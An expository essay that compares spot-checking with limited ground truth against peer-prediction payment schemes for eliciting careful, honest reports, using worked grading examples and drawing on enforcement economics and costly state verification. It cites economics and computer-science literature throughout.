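# Spot-checking with limited ground truth versus peer-consistency incentives

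## Two ways to pay for honest reports when the truth is costly to find

Spot-checking and peer prediction are two ways to pay for judgments when a buyer cannot afford to verify every one. Under spot-checking, the buyer compares a few randomly chosen reports with trusted judgments of the same items and pays for accuracy. Under peer prediction, the buyer verifies nothing and pays each person according to how their reports relate to other people's. This avoids the expert time that spot-checking requires, but it rewards people for giving reports that are consistent with one another, even if those reports are wrong. Economists and computer scientists disagree about which method gives people better reasons to work carefully and report honestly, and about whether a buyer who can afford a few checks gains anything by adding peer comparison.

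The problem comes up whenever many judgments are needed and few experts are available. An instructor has several hundred essays and only two teaching assistants, so the students grade each other. A website hires strangers to say which of its images are violent. Yu (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, adds conference peer review and the human feedback used to train language models, where there is often no objective truth to check a report against. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, cite an estimate that Meta spent more than $25 million on preference data (people's choices between rival model answers) for its language model Llama 2. They point out that labelers with no reason to take care may not bother to distinguish a truthful answer from one that only sounds authoritative.

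Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*, identify two problems for a buyer of reports, underprovision and dishonesty. People may not report because forming an opinion takes time and the benefit goes to someone else. Those who have formed an opinion may still misreport it to be nice, avoid retaliation or look good. A flat fee per report solves neither problem. Waggoner and Chen (2014), in *Output Agreement Mechanisms and Common Knowledge*, give the example of a multiple-choice questionnaire, where ticking (a) for every question is easier than answering properly and earns the same flat fee.

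The buyer wants a *careful report*, in which the reporter makes the effort to examine the item and then states what they found. The buyer has few *trusted reports*, which are judgments by people with no stake in the payment, such as teaching assistants or hired experts. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that some trusted reports are virtually always available at a price. They model trusted reports as unbiased but noisy, so a trusted report can be wrong. If trusted reports were cheap, the buyer would get one for every item and wouldn't need the crowd.

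### Spot-checking

Suppose a student has graded five essays. For each essay, the instructor randomly decides whether a teaching assistant will grade it too, with a probability the student knew beforehand. If the assistant grades it, the student's reward for that essay depends on how closely the two grades agree. Otherwise, the student gets a fixed reward whatever grade they gave. Because the instructor decides after the student has finished grading, the student can't grade carefully only the essays that will be checked. The reward can be money, course marks or points on a website, as long as people want it.

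A common variant uses *gold questions*, which are items the buyer already knows the answers to and mixes unmarked into the work. The buyer gets the trusted judgment before the work starts instead of afterwards, but the reporter's incentives are the same as long as the gold questions look like the others.

### Output agreement and its equilibria

Peer prediction pays reporters according to how their reports relate to other reporters' reports, without using ground truth. The simplest form is *output agreement*, in which two people judge the same item and each earns a fixed sum if their answers match. The ESP game, an online game that Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish described in 2004, worked this way. Two players saw the same image and scored when both had typed the same word. According to Waggoner and Chen, the game gathered labels for over a hundred million images. They also note that such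 a game tends to miss specialized knowledge, since a player who recognizes a woodcock does better to type "bird" because the partner may not know the species.

Some numbers show how the incentives work. Essays are good or bad with equal probability. A student who reads an essay carefully judges it correctly 80% of the time, and reading carefully costs 0.06, in units where agreement pays 1. Two students, Ada and Max, grade the same essay, and their mistakes are independent. If both read carefully, they agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04), which comes to 0.68, or 0.62 after the cost of reading. If Ada reads and Max writes "good" on everything, they agree half the time. If both write "good" on everything, they always agree. Ada's pay, net of her effort, is then:

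| | Max reads carefully | Max always writes "good" |
|---|---|---|
| Ada reads carefully | 0.62 | 0.44 |
| Ada always writes "good" | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies in which no reporter can gain by changing only their own. Careful grading by both students is an equilibrium. If Max reads the essays, Ada gets 0.62 for reading them too, 0.50 for not reading, and 0.26 for reading and then reporting the opposite of what she found. But both students writing "good" on everything is also an equilibrium. If Max does this and Ada starts grading carefully, her pay drops from 1 to 0.44 because she loses the money on the essays where she finds something wrong.

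A *dominant strategy* is one that is best for a reporter whatever the others do. Ada has none in this game, because her best choice depends on Max's. A *Pareto dominant equilibrium* is one that every reporter likes at least as well as any other equilibrium, and under output agreement it is the one that tells the instructor nothing: 1 each, against 0.62 each for honest work. (Writing "bad" on everything pays the same 1.)

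Under spot-checking, Ada's pay depends only on her own grade and the teaching assistant's, so nothing Max does affects it. If careful reading is her best choice, it is therefore a dominant strategy.

Cleverer payment rules can make equilibria in which reports carry no information less attractive, but they can hardly eliminate them. Waggoner and Chen prove that such an equilibrium is virtually unavoidable when the buyer verifies nothing. The buyer can then base a reporter's pay only on the other reports. If those reports don't depend on the item, looking at the item doesn't help the reporter predict them.

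Output agreement also has a defect that is hidden when good and bad experiences are equally likely and appears when one is more common. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a product is equally likely to be high or low quality, and a buyer has a good experience 85% of the time if quality is high and 45% if it is low. Good experiences are therefore more common overall, and even a buyer who has just had a bad one should expect the next rater to report a good one with probability 0.54. If raters are paid for matching, that buyer expects to earn more by lying than by reporting the bad experience.

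Their remedy gave peer prediction its name. The center that collects the ratings treats each one as a forecast of another rater's rating and pays for the quality of the forecast. It uses a *proper scoring rule*, a formula under which an honest forecast earns the most on average. In their example, with a logarithmic rule, the unhappy rater expects a score of −0.69 for telling the truth and −0.75 for claiming a good experience. The center can multiply the scores until the payment makes the effort worthwhile, and add a constant so that nobody ends up owing money. However, the center has to know the probabilities that go into the forecasts, and the blind equilibria remain. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016) show in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* that with two possible answers, a careful choice of scoring rule and a small change to the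 payments can make truth-telling the best-paid equilibrium, but the center still has to know those probabilities.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, removed the need for most of that knowledge by having each person judge several items. If two students both call an essay "good", an instructor who sees only those two reports cannot tell whether the students read carefully or write "good" on everything. The instructor can tell with several essays, because if both students always write "good", one student's report on one essay will also match the other's report on an unrelated essay.

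Their rule pays Ada, for an essay that she shares with Max,

reward = A − [ f·g + (1 − f)(1 − g) ]

where A is 1 if the two grades match and 0 if not, f is the share of "good" among some other essays that Ada graded, and g is the same share for Max, with no essay counted in both. The bracket is the rate at which two people with those habits would match by luck. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, describe a stripped-down version: Ada earns 1 if she and Max agree on a shared bonus task, and loses 1 if her answer on a second task happens to match his answer on a third.

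In the example, two students who write "good" on everything now get 1 − 1 = 0. Two who toss coins get 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 on average. Two careful readers agree on 0.68 of essays, compared with 0.50 by chance, so each expects 0.18, or 0.12 after the cost of reading. Honest work is now the best-paid equilibrium. Dasgupta and Ghosh prove this in general for two-answer tasks, provided that reporters who try are right more than half the time and that the items look alike beforehand. One other equilibrium ties with honest work, in which everyone works hard and then reports the opposite of what they found. Dasgupta and Ghosh call this equilibrium unnatural and risky, which seems fair.

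The idle equilibrium still exists, but now it pays nothing. If Max writes "good" on everything, Ada's expected reward is zero whatever she does, and reading would cost her 0.06. So careful work is still not a dominant strategy. The reward on a single essay can also be negative, which is a practical problem because many buyers face *limited liability*, a floor below which a reporter's pay cannot fall. Dasgupta and Ghosh suggest adding 1 to every payment. This solves the problem, but the idle student in the example then collects 1.00 per essay and the careful one 1.18.

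Most later work on multi-task peer prediction builds on this idea. Shnayder and colleagues extended it to tasks with more than two answers. Aznag, Bowers and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction*, state the general requirement that scrambling one's reports must never raise one's expected pay, and that reports that are independent of each other must earn zero. They also show that, for two-answer tasks, a rule that uses a fixed number of shared items needs at least four to meet this requirement for every pattern of correlation between reporters, unless it always pays zero.

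Dasgupta and Ghosh considered random checking but set it aside in two footnotes. They called it "very wasteful of effort" at the scale needed for good incentives, and omitted the formal statement. Three years later, Gao and colleagues argued nearly the opposite and gave a proof, but Xu and colleagues have since challenged its assumptions.

### Three ways for a report to go wrong

Much of that dispute depends on which failure the buyer has most reason to fear. The simplest is a worker who doesn't look, such as one who is supposed to screen images for objectionable content but marks them all clean. Output agreement can pay well for this, but subtracting the agreement expected by chance removes the reward.

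A reporter can also find out the truth and then misreport it, like the unhappy customer who expects everyone else to be satisfied. Shnayder and colleagues therefore treat effort and honesty as separate requirements. A payment rule should give people a strict incentive to find something out and no incentive to misstate what they found. A rule can meet the honesty requirement but fail the effort requirement because its payments are too small to cover the work.

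Coordinating on a cheap signal is harder to stop. A *cheap signal* is a feature that takes almost no effort to see and on which careless reporters can agree. Gao and colleagues mention an essay's length, formatting and grammatical errors. Suppose half the essays are long, length has nothing to do with quality, and Ada and Max both write "good" only on the long ones. They agree on every shared essay, and on different essays they match half the time. The rule of Dasgupta and Ghosh pays each of them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 for no work, while careful reading would net 0.12. The rule subtracts agreement that doesn't depend on the essay being reviewed, but it can't distinguish agreement based on length from agreement based on quality. The proofs that honest work is the best-paid equilibrium assume that each reporter has only one piece of information about each item, and Gao and colleagues think that assumption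 is often false in practice.

Language models have since given workers a low-effort signal for almost any labeling task. Two workers who paste the same question into the same model will tend to agree, even if neither has read it. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) cite a study in which as many as 40% of workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, used a language model to cheat at summarizing text. They write that ordinary peer prediction is ineffective when workers can coordinate on such answers.

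A trusted report prevents the trick to the extent that the low-effort signal is uninformative about quality. The teaching assistant reads the essay, so grading by length gains a student nothing unless length tracks quality. Gao and colleagues note that if an effortless signal tracked quality perfectly, no amount of checking would get students to read the essays, and the instructor would have no reason to want them to.

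Suppose Ada and Max's instructor brings in a teaching assistant who is right 90% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of theirs. If Ada grades carefully, her grade matches the assistant's when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), so they agree on 74% of essays. If she doesn't read the essays, they agree on 50%, whether she writes "good" on everything, tosses a coin or goes by length, because the assistant's verdicts split evenly between good and bad and none of these methods helps her predict them.

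## How often to check and how large the penalty must be

Careful reading therefore raises Ada's chance of matching the assistant by 0.24. Whether that is worth the 0.06 it costs her depends on how often the assistant checks and how much rides on the result. Let p be the probability that the assistant grades a given essay. Let B be the stake, meaning the difference between what Ada gets for matching the assistant and what she gets for failing to match. If she reads, the checks bring her p × B × 0.74 on average, less 0.06 for the effort. If she doesn't read, they bring her p × B × 0.50. Her reward for unchecked essays is the same either way, so it drops out. Reading pays when

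p × B × 0.24 ≥ 0.06

or, in general, when (probability of a check) × (stake) × (gain in agreement from care) is at least the cost of care.

The assistant has to check 25% of the essays with a stake of 1, about 8% with a stake of 3, and 1% with a stake of 25. No separate condition is needed to keep Ada honest, because once she has read an essay, reporting the opposite of what she found would match the assistant only 26% of the time.

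In *Report-Sensitive Spot-Checking in Peer-Grading Systems*, Zarkoob, Fu and Leyton-Brown (2019) derive this minimum for two possible grades when students and assistants are equally accurate. Gao and colleagues state it for any way of scoring a checked report, as the rate at which a student is indifferent between reading carefully and using the best strategy that takes no effort.

### When no amount of checking is enough

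The assistant can check at most every essay, so sometimes no checking rate meets the condition. In the example, a stake below 0.25 is too small even if the assistant grades every essay. Zarkoob and colleagues point out that instructors often can't adjust the stake, because peer review counts for a fixed part of the course grade.

A checker that makes mistakes also raises the required checking rate. If the assistant were always right, careful reading would raise Ada's agreement with it by 0.30, and checking 20% of essays would be enough. If the assistant were right 70% of the time, the gain would be 0.12, and it would have to check 50% of essays. At 60% accuracy it would have to check every essay, and below that no checking rate would be enough at a stake of 1.

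Even a good checker can fail if most essays deserve the same grade. Suppose 80% are good, and Ada and the assistant are as accurate as before. Ada still matches the assistant 74% of the time if she reads the essays. But the assistant now calls 74% of essays good, so she would match just as often by writing "good" on everything. Reading carefully therefore gains her nothing, however large the stake.

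The instructor can fix this by changing how matches are scored. Gao and colleagues subtract chance agreement from the score of a checked report, much as Dasgupta and Ghosh do when comparing peers. Writing "good" on everything then earns nothing, careful reading earns about 0.15 per check, and a 39% checking rate is enough. Zarkoob and colleagues instead make the probability of a check depend on the grade the student reports.

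Low-effort signals also shrink the gain from reading. If grading by length matches the assistant 60% of the time rather than 50%, the required rate at a stake of 1 rises from 25% to 43%, and if it matches 68% of the time, the assistant has to check everything. If Ada has a language model whose grades match the assistant's 74% of the time, she has no reason to read at any stake. Gao and colleagues exclude these cases by assuming that a student who is certain of a check prefers to read.

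### The case for rare checks and large penalties

The condition depends only on the product of p and B, so an instructor who triples the stake needs a third as many checks. Checks take an expert's time, while a larger stake seems to have no drawback. In a class of 300 students who grade five essays each, a stake of 1 requires 375 checks and a stake of 25 requires 15. Under this condition alone, the instructor could raise the stake further and check almost nothing.

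Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, made this argument about criminal law. He treats a would-be offender as someone who weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) calculates that a one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine is roughly equivalent to a punishment of $100. If offenders care only about the expected punishment, the state can halve the probability of conviction and double the fine without changing anyone's behavior. It then needs fewer police officers, judges and juries. It can keep halving and doubling, so the cheapest policy is a probability close to zero and an enormous fine.

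Becker thought this might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished convicts so severely while convicting so few offenders. But he didn't consider the argument conclusive, and his essay contains some of the objections that later writers developed. The argument also assumes that people believe the checks will happen, and that belief is hard to sustain if the checker expects to find nothing wrong.

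### What a reporter can lose

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, observe that Becker didn't formally consider an upper limit on fines. With a limit, his argument implies that the fine for any offense should be everything the offender owns, which many scholars have found unrealistic. The limit also restricts how rare enforcement can become. If the state catches 1% of offenders, the fine for an act that does $1,000 of harm has to be $100,000 to deter it, and someone who owns less than that will be underdeterred.

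Most buyers of reports face a much tighter limit on penalties. A website can refuse to pay a labeler but can't easily bill them. Suppose an instructor pays a fixed fee per essay and withholds it when a check fails. A stake of 25 then requires a fee of 25 for every essay, including the 99% that nobody checks, even though the reading costs Ada only 0.06. Checking so rarely keeps the cost of checks low but makes the wages absurdly high.

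Bonuses avoid much of this problem, since no reporter ever owes anything. In the scheme of Zarkoob and colleagues, a student earns nothing for an unchecked essay and the full stake for matching the assistant on a checked one. If Ada is careful, she expects to earn 0.185 per essay whether the assistant checks 25% of essays at a stake of 1 or 1% at a stake of 25, because the bonus is 25 times larger but comes 25 times less often. The buyer's budget and the workers' trust that the buyer will pay a large prize now limit the stake. In a course, the limit is lower, since an instructor can't give a student more than full marks.

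When the stake has reached its limit, only more checking can increase effort, and the buyer has to decide where to stop. Some students find reading harder than others, and a student whose burden from reading is 0.12 instead of 0.06 needs a 50% checking rate at a stake of 1. Polinsky and Shavell show that when enforcement is costly, the state should leave some harmful acts undeterred, because the people on the margin gain nearly as much from the act as everyone else loses. By the same reasoning, an instructor shouldn't keep adding checks until the last reluctant student reads, unless that student's grades are worth the assistant's time.

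### Dislike of risk

Becker thought risk aversion strengthened his case. People who dislike gambles are easier to deter with a small chance of a terrible outcome, so the state can save even more on enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, proved that the best fine may still be below the maximum. An ordinary fine only transfers money, but the risk of a ruinous fine harms people without benefiting anyone.

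Suppose Ada has 30 and her satisfaction from money grows with its square root. Losing 25 then hurts her about 35 times as much as losing 1, so with a penalty of 25 the instructor needs to check only 0.7% of essays instead of 1%. At that rate, Ada still loses an average of 0.046 per essay through unlucky mismatches even if she is careful, and she would pay 0.065 to avoid the risk. The difference of 0.019 is wasted, and it equals almost a third of the cost of reading. The instructor bears this loss if Ada must be paid enough to stay.

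In this example, the waste is probably too small to justify more frequent checks. Raising the penalty from 1 to 25 saves about 0.24 checks per essay, so the large penalty is still cheaper unless a check costs less than about 0.08. An assistant's time is likely to cost more than that if a student's time costs 0.06. This fits Polinsky and Shavell's general result that the fine must be below its maximum when raising the probability of detection is cheap enough. Spot-checking exists because checks are expensive, so risk aversion is a weaker objection here than it is for parking fines, for example.

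### Careful reporters who fail the check

Polinsky and Shavell find that the maximum fine can still be best when people are risk-averse, if the law punishes only those who fall below some standard. People who comply never pay the fine, so its size doesn't expose them to risk. This result requires enforcement without mistakes, so it doesn't carry over to spot-checking. Spot-checking also aims to punish only careless students, but comparing two noisy judgments produces many mistakes.

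Ada fails 26% of her checks even when she reads carefully. On 8% of checked essays she is right and the assistant is wrong, and on 18% she makes an honest mistake and the assistant is right. She would still fail 20% of her checks if the assistant were perfect. A student who doesn't read fails 50%, so if half the class reads and half doesn't, about a third of the failed checks belong to students who did the work.

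Penalizing some careful students is tolerable when the stakes are small. If all 300 students read carefully, 375 checks lead to about 98 penalties of 1 each. With 15 checks at a stake of 25, the total is the same, but it all falls on about four students, who lose 25 each for work that was no worse than anyone else's.

Wrongful penalties also weaken the incentive to take care. Stigler observes that convicting innocent people encourages crime, because it reduces what a person gains by staying innocent. The spot-checking condition already accounts for this, because the 0.24 is the careless student's 50% failure rate minus the careful student's 26%. If careful students never failed, the difference would be 0.50 and the instructor could check 12% of essays instead of 25%.

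Large penalties may also change how checkers and workers behave. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict if the punishment is very severe. Similarly, a teaching assistant who knows that a student will lose 25 for a mismatch has reason to look for a way to agree with the student. If the assistant excuses nine mismatches in ten, the effective stake falls to 2.5, and the instructor needs to check 10% of essays rather than 1%. Polinsky and Shavell add that heavy sanctions can lead offenders to work harder at avoiding detection. Workers facing a large penalty on gold questions have more reason to find out which questions those are.

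### Small faults and large ones

Stigler also objected that maximum penalties remove *marginal deterrence*, his term for the incentive to commit a smaller offense rather than a larger one. If the punishment for stealing $5 is the loss of a hand, the thief may as well steal $5,000.

On a ten-point scale, a fixed penalty can deter small lies but not the larger ones, which matter more. This problem doesn't arise with only two grades, because every lie is the same size. Ignoring honest disagreements for now, suppose Ada wants to help a friend, each extra mark is worth 0.05 to her, and the penalty for any discrepancy with the assistant's grade is 25. If the assistant checks 0.5% of essays, the expected penalty for lying is 0.125. Adding one or two marks isn't worth it, but adding five gains her 0.125 after the expected penalty, and adding more gains her more.

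The instructor can make the penalty proportional to the discrepancy, with the full 25 for the largest possible one, nine marks. The penalty for a one-mark discrepancy is then about 2.8. To deter a one-mark lie, the assistant has to check 1.8% of essays, compared with 0.2% under a flat penalty of 25, so scaling the penalty loses some of the reduction in checking that large penalties allow.

Even with two grades, the checking rate must account for partial effort. The 25% rate assumes that Ada either reads carefully or doesn't read at all. Suppose she can also skim, which takes 0.02 of effort and gives her the right verdict 70% of the time. A skimmer matches the assistant on 66% of essays. At a 25% checking rate and a stake of 1, Ada skims because it nets her 0.145 per essay, while careful reading and no reading each net 0.125. Reading carefully instead of skimming raises her agreement by only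 0.08 and takes another 0.04 of effort, so the assistant must check at least half the essays to make it worthwhile. A buyer who ignores partial effort when setting the rate will probably get mediocre work.

### Judging a reporter on many checks together

The problem of wrongful penalties comes mostly from punishing people on very little evidence. Stigler suggests treating the choice of penalty as a statistical problem, in which the state estimates a person's lasting tendency to offend from a sample of their behavior. The estimate improves the longer the state observes the person.

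Suppose Ada carefully grades five essays a week for sixteen weeks, 80 in all. If each essay has a 25% chance of being checked and the penalty for each mismatch is 1, she loses 5.2 on average over the whole period, and almost always between 1 and 10. If the chance is 1% and the penalty is 25, she still loses 5.2 on average, but about four in five careful students lose nothing and the rest lose 25 or more.

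Frequent checks also allow the instructor to stop punishing single mismatches. The instructor can wait until the end and impose one penalty on any student who has failed at least 40% of their checks. The chance of a penalty is then:

| Checks per student | Student who reads carefully | Student who doesn't read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26% | 50% |
| 5 | 39% | 81% |
| 20 | 12% | 87% |
| 50 | 2% | 94% |

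Five checks are too few to protect the careful student under this rule, since two unlucky mismatches would fail her. With 20 checks, the two kinds of student get quite different results, and with 50 the instructor rarely confuses them.

The penalty has to be larger because it now has to motivate Ada to read all 80 essays. If the assistant checks 20 of them, a penalty of about 6.4 makes reading everything better than reading nothing, but it takes a penalty of about 9.2 to keep her from skipping just a few. Even so, if Ada is careful, she now expects to lose only 1.1 over the sixteen weeks, compared with 5.2 when the assistant makes the same 20 checks and every mismatch carries a penalty of 1.

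This works only if Ada doesn't learn her running score. If she knew after twelve weeks that she had passed nearly every check, she could stop reading with little risk, and if she knew she had already failed eight, she would have no reason to keep reading. Each person must also complete many tasks. At a 25% checking rate, a student who grades five essays gets one or two checks, and a worker who labels ten images and leaves the site may get none.

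Suppose the assistant has time for only 300 checks, an average of one per student. The assistant can check one randomly chosen essay from each of the 300 students, with a penalty of 20, and 26% of careful students will be penalized. Alternatively, the instructor can pick 15 students at random after the term ends and have the assistant check 20 essays from each. Fewer than 1% of careful students then lose anything, but the penalty has to be about 180.

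## Economic models in which checking the truth is costly

In the schemes described so far, the instructor mostly decides which essays to check without looking at the grades that students gave them. Economists who study loans, insurance and taxes usually let the checker see the report before deciding whether to check it. They call their models *costly state verification*, because one party knows a fact (the "state") and the other can learn it only by paying for an audit. In most of these models the reporter learns the fact for free, so the only question is whether they report it honestly. Most also assume that an audit always reveals the truth.

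In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) tried to explain why so many financial contracts are simple. Closely held firms issue bonds that pay a fixed sum unless the firm goes bankrupt, even though a lender and a borrower who share a project's risk should in theory agree on a repayment that varies with how well the project does.

In Townsend's model, only the borrower sees what the project returns. Before anyone knows the return, the borrower and lender agree on which returns will lead to an audit and how much the borrower will pay in each case. The payment must be the same for every return that doesn't lead to an audit, because otherwise the borrower would claim whichever of those returns carried the lowest payment. A borrower whose return calls for an audit must prefer having one, so the payment after an audit, plus any audit cost the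 borrower bears, must be lower than the fixed payment.

Suppose a project returns 20, 60, 100 or 140 with equal probability. An audit costs the lender 8, and the lender will take part only if it expects to receive 45 after paying for audits. The average return is 80, so the borrower expects to keep 35 minus the average cost of the audits.

One possible contract gives the lender a fixed share of the return. The borrower would like to understate the return, so the lender has to audit every claim except one of 140, which the borrower has no reason to make falsely. The lender audits three times in four, at an average cost of 6. The lender's share has to be about 64%, and the borrower expects to keep 29.

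Under a debt contract, the borrower owes 56 whatever the project returns. If the borrower claims to have only 20, the lender audits and takes all of it. An audit costs 8 and happens one time in four, so the lender expects ¼ × (20 − 8) + ¾ × 56 = 45. The expected audit cost is only 2, which leaves the borrower an expected 33.

The lender takes everything in a default because leniency would lead to more audits. If it took nothing from a borrower who had earned 20, the fixed repayment would have to rise above 60. A borrower who had earned 60 couldn't pay that either, so the lender would have to audit them too. The repayment would then be 68, and half of all projects would end in an audit.

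Gale and Hellwig (1985), in *Incentive-Compatible Debt Contracts*, show that this standard debt contract is the best one in a simple model of borrowing and lending. They also find that whenever there is a chance of costly bankruptcy, the parties invest less than they would if everyone could see the returns. Townsend's borrower dislikes risk, so the best contract can leave them something after an audit, but audits still happen only when returns are low. Townsend also interprets the same model as a theory of insurance, in which a policyholder makes a claim only if the loss exceeds a deductible, and the insurer verifies every claim.

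Townsend's first constraint matters most to a buyer of reports. If nobody will ever check a report and there is nothing else to compare it with, the buyer can't let the reporter's pay depend on it.

### Random audits and rewards for honesty

The debt contract is the best only among contracts in which the lender either always or never audits a given claim. Townsend shows that random audits can do better, and calls this "a major criticism of the deterministic scheme".

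In the example, the lender can audit 89% of defaults instead of all of them if it takes everything from a borrower it catches lying. The saving is small because a borrower who earned 60 keeps only about 4 after repaying the loan, and so loses little by being caught. A borrower who earned 140 has 84 to lose, so a 30% chance of an audit would be enough to keep them honest. If the lender could impose much harsher penalties, audits could become very rare, as in Becker's argument about fines.

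Rewards can also reduce the number of audits. Suppose half of all taxpayers earn 40 and half earn 100, and a tax office wants to collect 10 from each low earner and 40 from each high earner. If it catches a high earner claiming to earn 40, it takes all 100. An honest high earner keeps 60, while a liar keeps 90 if there is no audit and nothing if there is one. The tax office therefore has to audit a third of the people who claim to earn 40 so that high earners gain nothing on average by lying.

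Now suppose that everyone who claims to earn 40 pays 14.3 at first, and the tax office refunds this in full if an audit shows that the claim was true. If the office audits 30% of low claims, honest low earners still pay 10 on average. Liars also pay 14.3 at first but never get the refund, so auditing 30% is now enough to deter them.

Border and Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Auditing and Plunder*, find that the best schemes generally combine random audits with rebates of this kind. The published version, *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987), assumes that the tax office can't refund more than the taxpayer paid. Without that limit, the tax office in the example could collect 40 from everyone, audit 1% of those who claim to be low earners, and make a net payment of 2,960 to each one who turned out to be honest. High earners would have no reason to lie, and low earners would still pay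 10 on average, but 99% of them would lose their whole income. The scheme has the same problem with risk as Becker's enormous fine, with a large reward in place of a large penalty.

Random audits can still be best when reporters dislike risk, a result that Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment*, attributes to Mookherjee and Png (1989). Small rewards for honesty also remain worthwhile. If the tax office starts by treating everyone who reports a low income equally, then moves a little money from those it doesn't audit to those whose audits confirm their reports, honest people face only a slight risk, which barely hurts them. Liars lose the whole amount because they never collect the reward.

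### Which reports to check

Border and Sobel find that the tax office should audit people more often the less wealth they report. In an exam, students are tempted to overstate their scores, so checks should become more frequent as the claimed score rises. Meir, Wagner and Ben-Porat (2026), in *Truthful Reporting of Competence with Minimal Verification*, consider a home exam in which students report their own scores and the teacher can call some of them in to retake it under supervision. They require that honesty is a dominant strategy, that an honest student never gets less than their true score, and that a student caught lying never gets less than a set minimum grade.

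Their rule has a cutoff. Anyone who reports a score at or below it gets the cutoff as a grade, without a check. Above the cutoff, the probability of a check is

(reported score − cutoff) / (reported score − lowest possible grade)

Suppose the cutoff is 50 out of 100 and a student caught lying gets 0. The teacher then checks a sixth of the students who claim 60 and half of those who claim 100. A student who lies expects a grade of 50 whatever they claim, which they could have had without lying. If the teacher could give a liar −100, checking a quarter of the students who claim 100 would be enough.

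This rule requires fewer checks but inflates grades, giving 50 to a student who deserves 30. Meir and colleagues prove that, when checks are accurate, no other rule that meets their requirements both checks fewer students and inflates grades less. If the lowest possible grade is 0 and some students deserve it, avoiding inflation entirely requires checking everyone.

### Whether the checker will really check

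These results assume that the checker keeps to the announced policy, even though the checks find no lies when the policy works. Once a borrower reports earning only 20, a lender who knows that borrowers are honest gains nothing by spending 8 to confirm it. But if borrowers realize that the lender won't check, they will stop being honest.

In the tax example, suppose an audit costs 6, the tax office can't commit to a policy in advance, and there are no refunds. Catching a liar brings in 100 instead of 10, a gain of 90, so an audit is worth its cost only if at least one low claim in 15 is false. If fewer are false, the tax office stops auditing, and then every high earner lies. If more are false, it audits every low claim, and then nobody lies. In equilibrium, about 7% of high earners lie, just enough to make audits worthwhile. The tax office audits a third of low claims, just enough to make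 high earners indifferent about lying. If an audit cost 18, a quarter of high earners would lie.

*Auditing Without Commitment* (Khalil, 1997) studies this problem for a buyer whose supplier privately knows whether its production costs are high or low. The supplier is tempted to exaggerate its costs, and the buyer can audit after delivery but can't promise to do so. An earlier version, Khalil's doctoral thesis *Essays on Information Gathering in Principal-Agent Contracts* (1991), gives the example of an employer who sometimes calls customers to check on a sales representative. The employment contract typically doesn't say how likely such calls are.

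Khalil finds that some cheating survives under the best contract, and that the buyer audits more often than a buyer who could commit. Under this contract, a supplier with high costs also produces more than it would if the buyer knew the costs, which makes the threat of an audit more believable. A larger order means a larger overpayment if the supplier is lying, so the buyer has more to gain from an audit, and less cheating is needed to make one worthwhile. As the penalty for cheating becomes very large, both cheating and auditing approach zero.

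*Truth-telling and the Role of Limited Liability in Costly State Verification* describes an exception: loan contracts under which borrowers tell the truth and lenders audit at random without having committed to do so. A checker can also give itself a reason to check. In Ahmadzadeh's model, a regulator sets pollution limits for a firm that knows its own technology. If the regulator can commit to the limits but not to inspections, it can promise a limit so strict that the firm will shut down unless the regulator inspects, so the regulator gets nothing if it skips the inspection.

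This makes inspections credible only when the regulator always inspects after a particular report. Ahmadzadeh finds that unless the regulator can commit to both the limits and the inspections, it loses the benefits of random inspections, including the ability to reward firms that prove honest. Random policies are also difficult for outsiders to enforce because, as Pollrich (2017) points out in *Mediated audits*, it is extremely hard to tell whether a checker is following them.

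Another solution is to delegate auditing to someone with different incentives. *Delegation as Commitment* (Melumad and Mookherjee, 1989) shows that a government can do as well as it would with full commitment by handing its audit policy to a manager whose pay depends only on publicly observable totals. The government can't do as well by keeping control of the policy and committing itself to the same totals.

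A buyer of reports probably finds it easier than a lender to carry out promised checks. Gold questions solve most of the problem, since the buyer pays for the trusted judgments before the work begins and has little reason not to use them. Similarly, an instructor can hire a teaching assistant for a fixed number of hours. The assistant's grades are useful even if every student grades honestly and carefully, because students make mistakes and a second judgment makes the final grade more accurate. In Townsend's model, by contrast, auditing an honest borrower produces no new information. The buyer is most likely to skip checks when it pays for each one separately and has come to trust the reporters.

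### Checks without payments

Some organizations can't use money to reward honesty. Suppose a university has one new post to give to a department, and each department knows how valuable the post would be there. They all want it, so they all have reason to exaggerate. The university can investigate a department's claim at a cost, but it can't fine anyone.

In *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification*, Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) propose choosing a favored candidate and a threshold in advance. Suppose a university is deciding which department gets a new post, the favored department is History, and the threshold is 70. If every other department reports a value below 70 for the post, History gets it and the university checks no reports. Otherwise, the university checks the department that reported the highest value and gives it the post only if the report is true.

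No department gains by lying. Physics can win only by making the highest claim, and the university would then investigate it. History gets the post without a check if the others report low values, whatever History says, and it faces the same investigation as anyone else if they don't. The university avoids a check whenever the other claims are low, but sometimes gives the post to a department that values it less. If Physics reports 60 and the post is worth only 40 to History, History still gets it.

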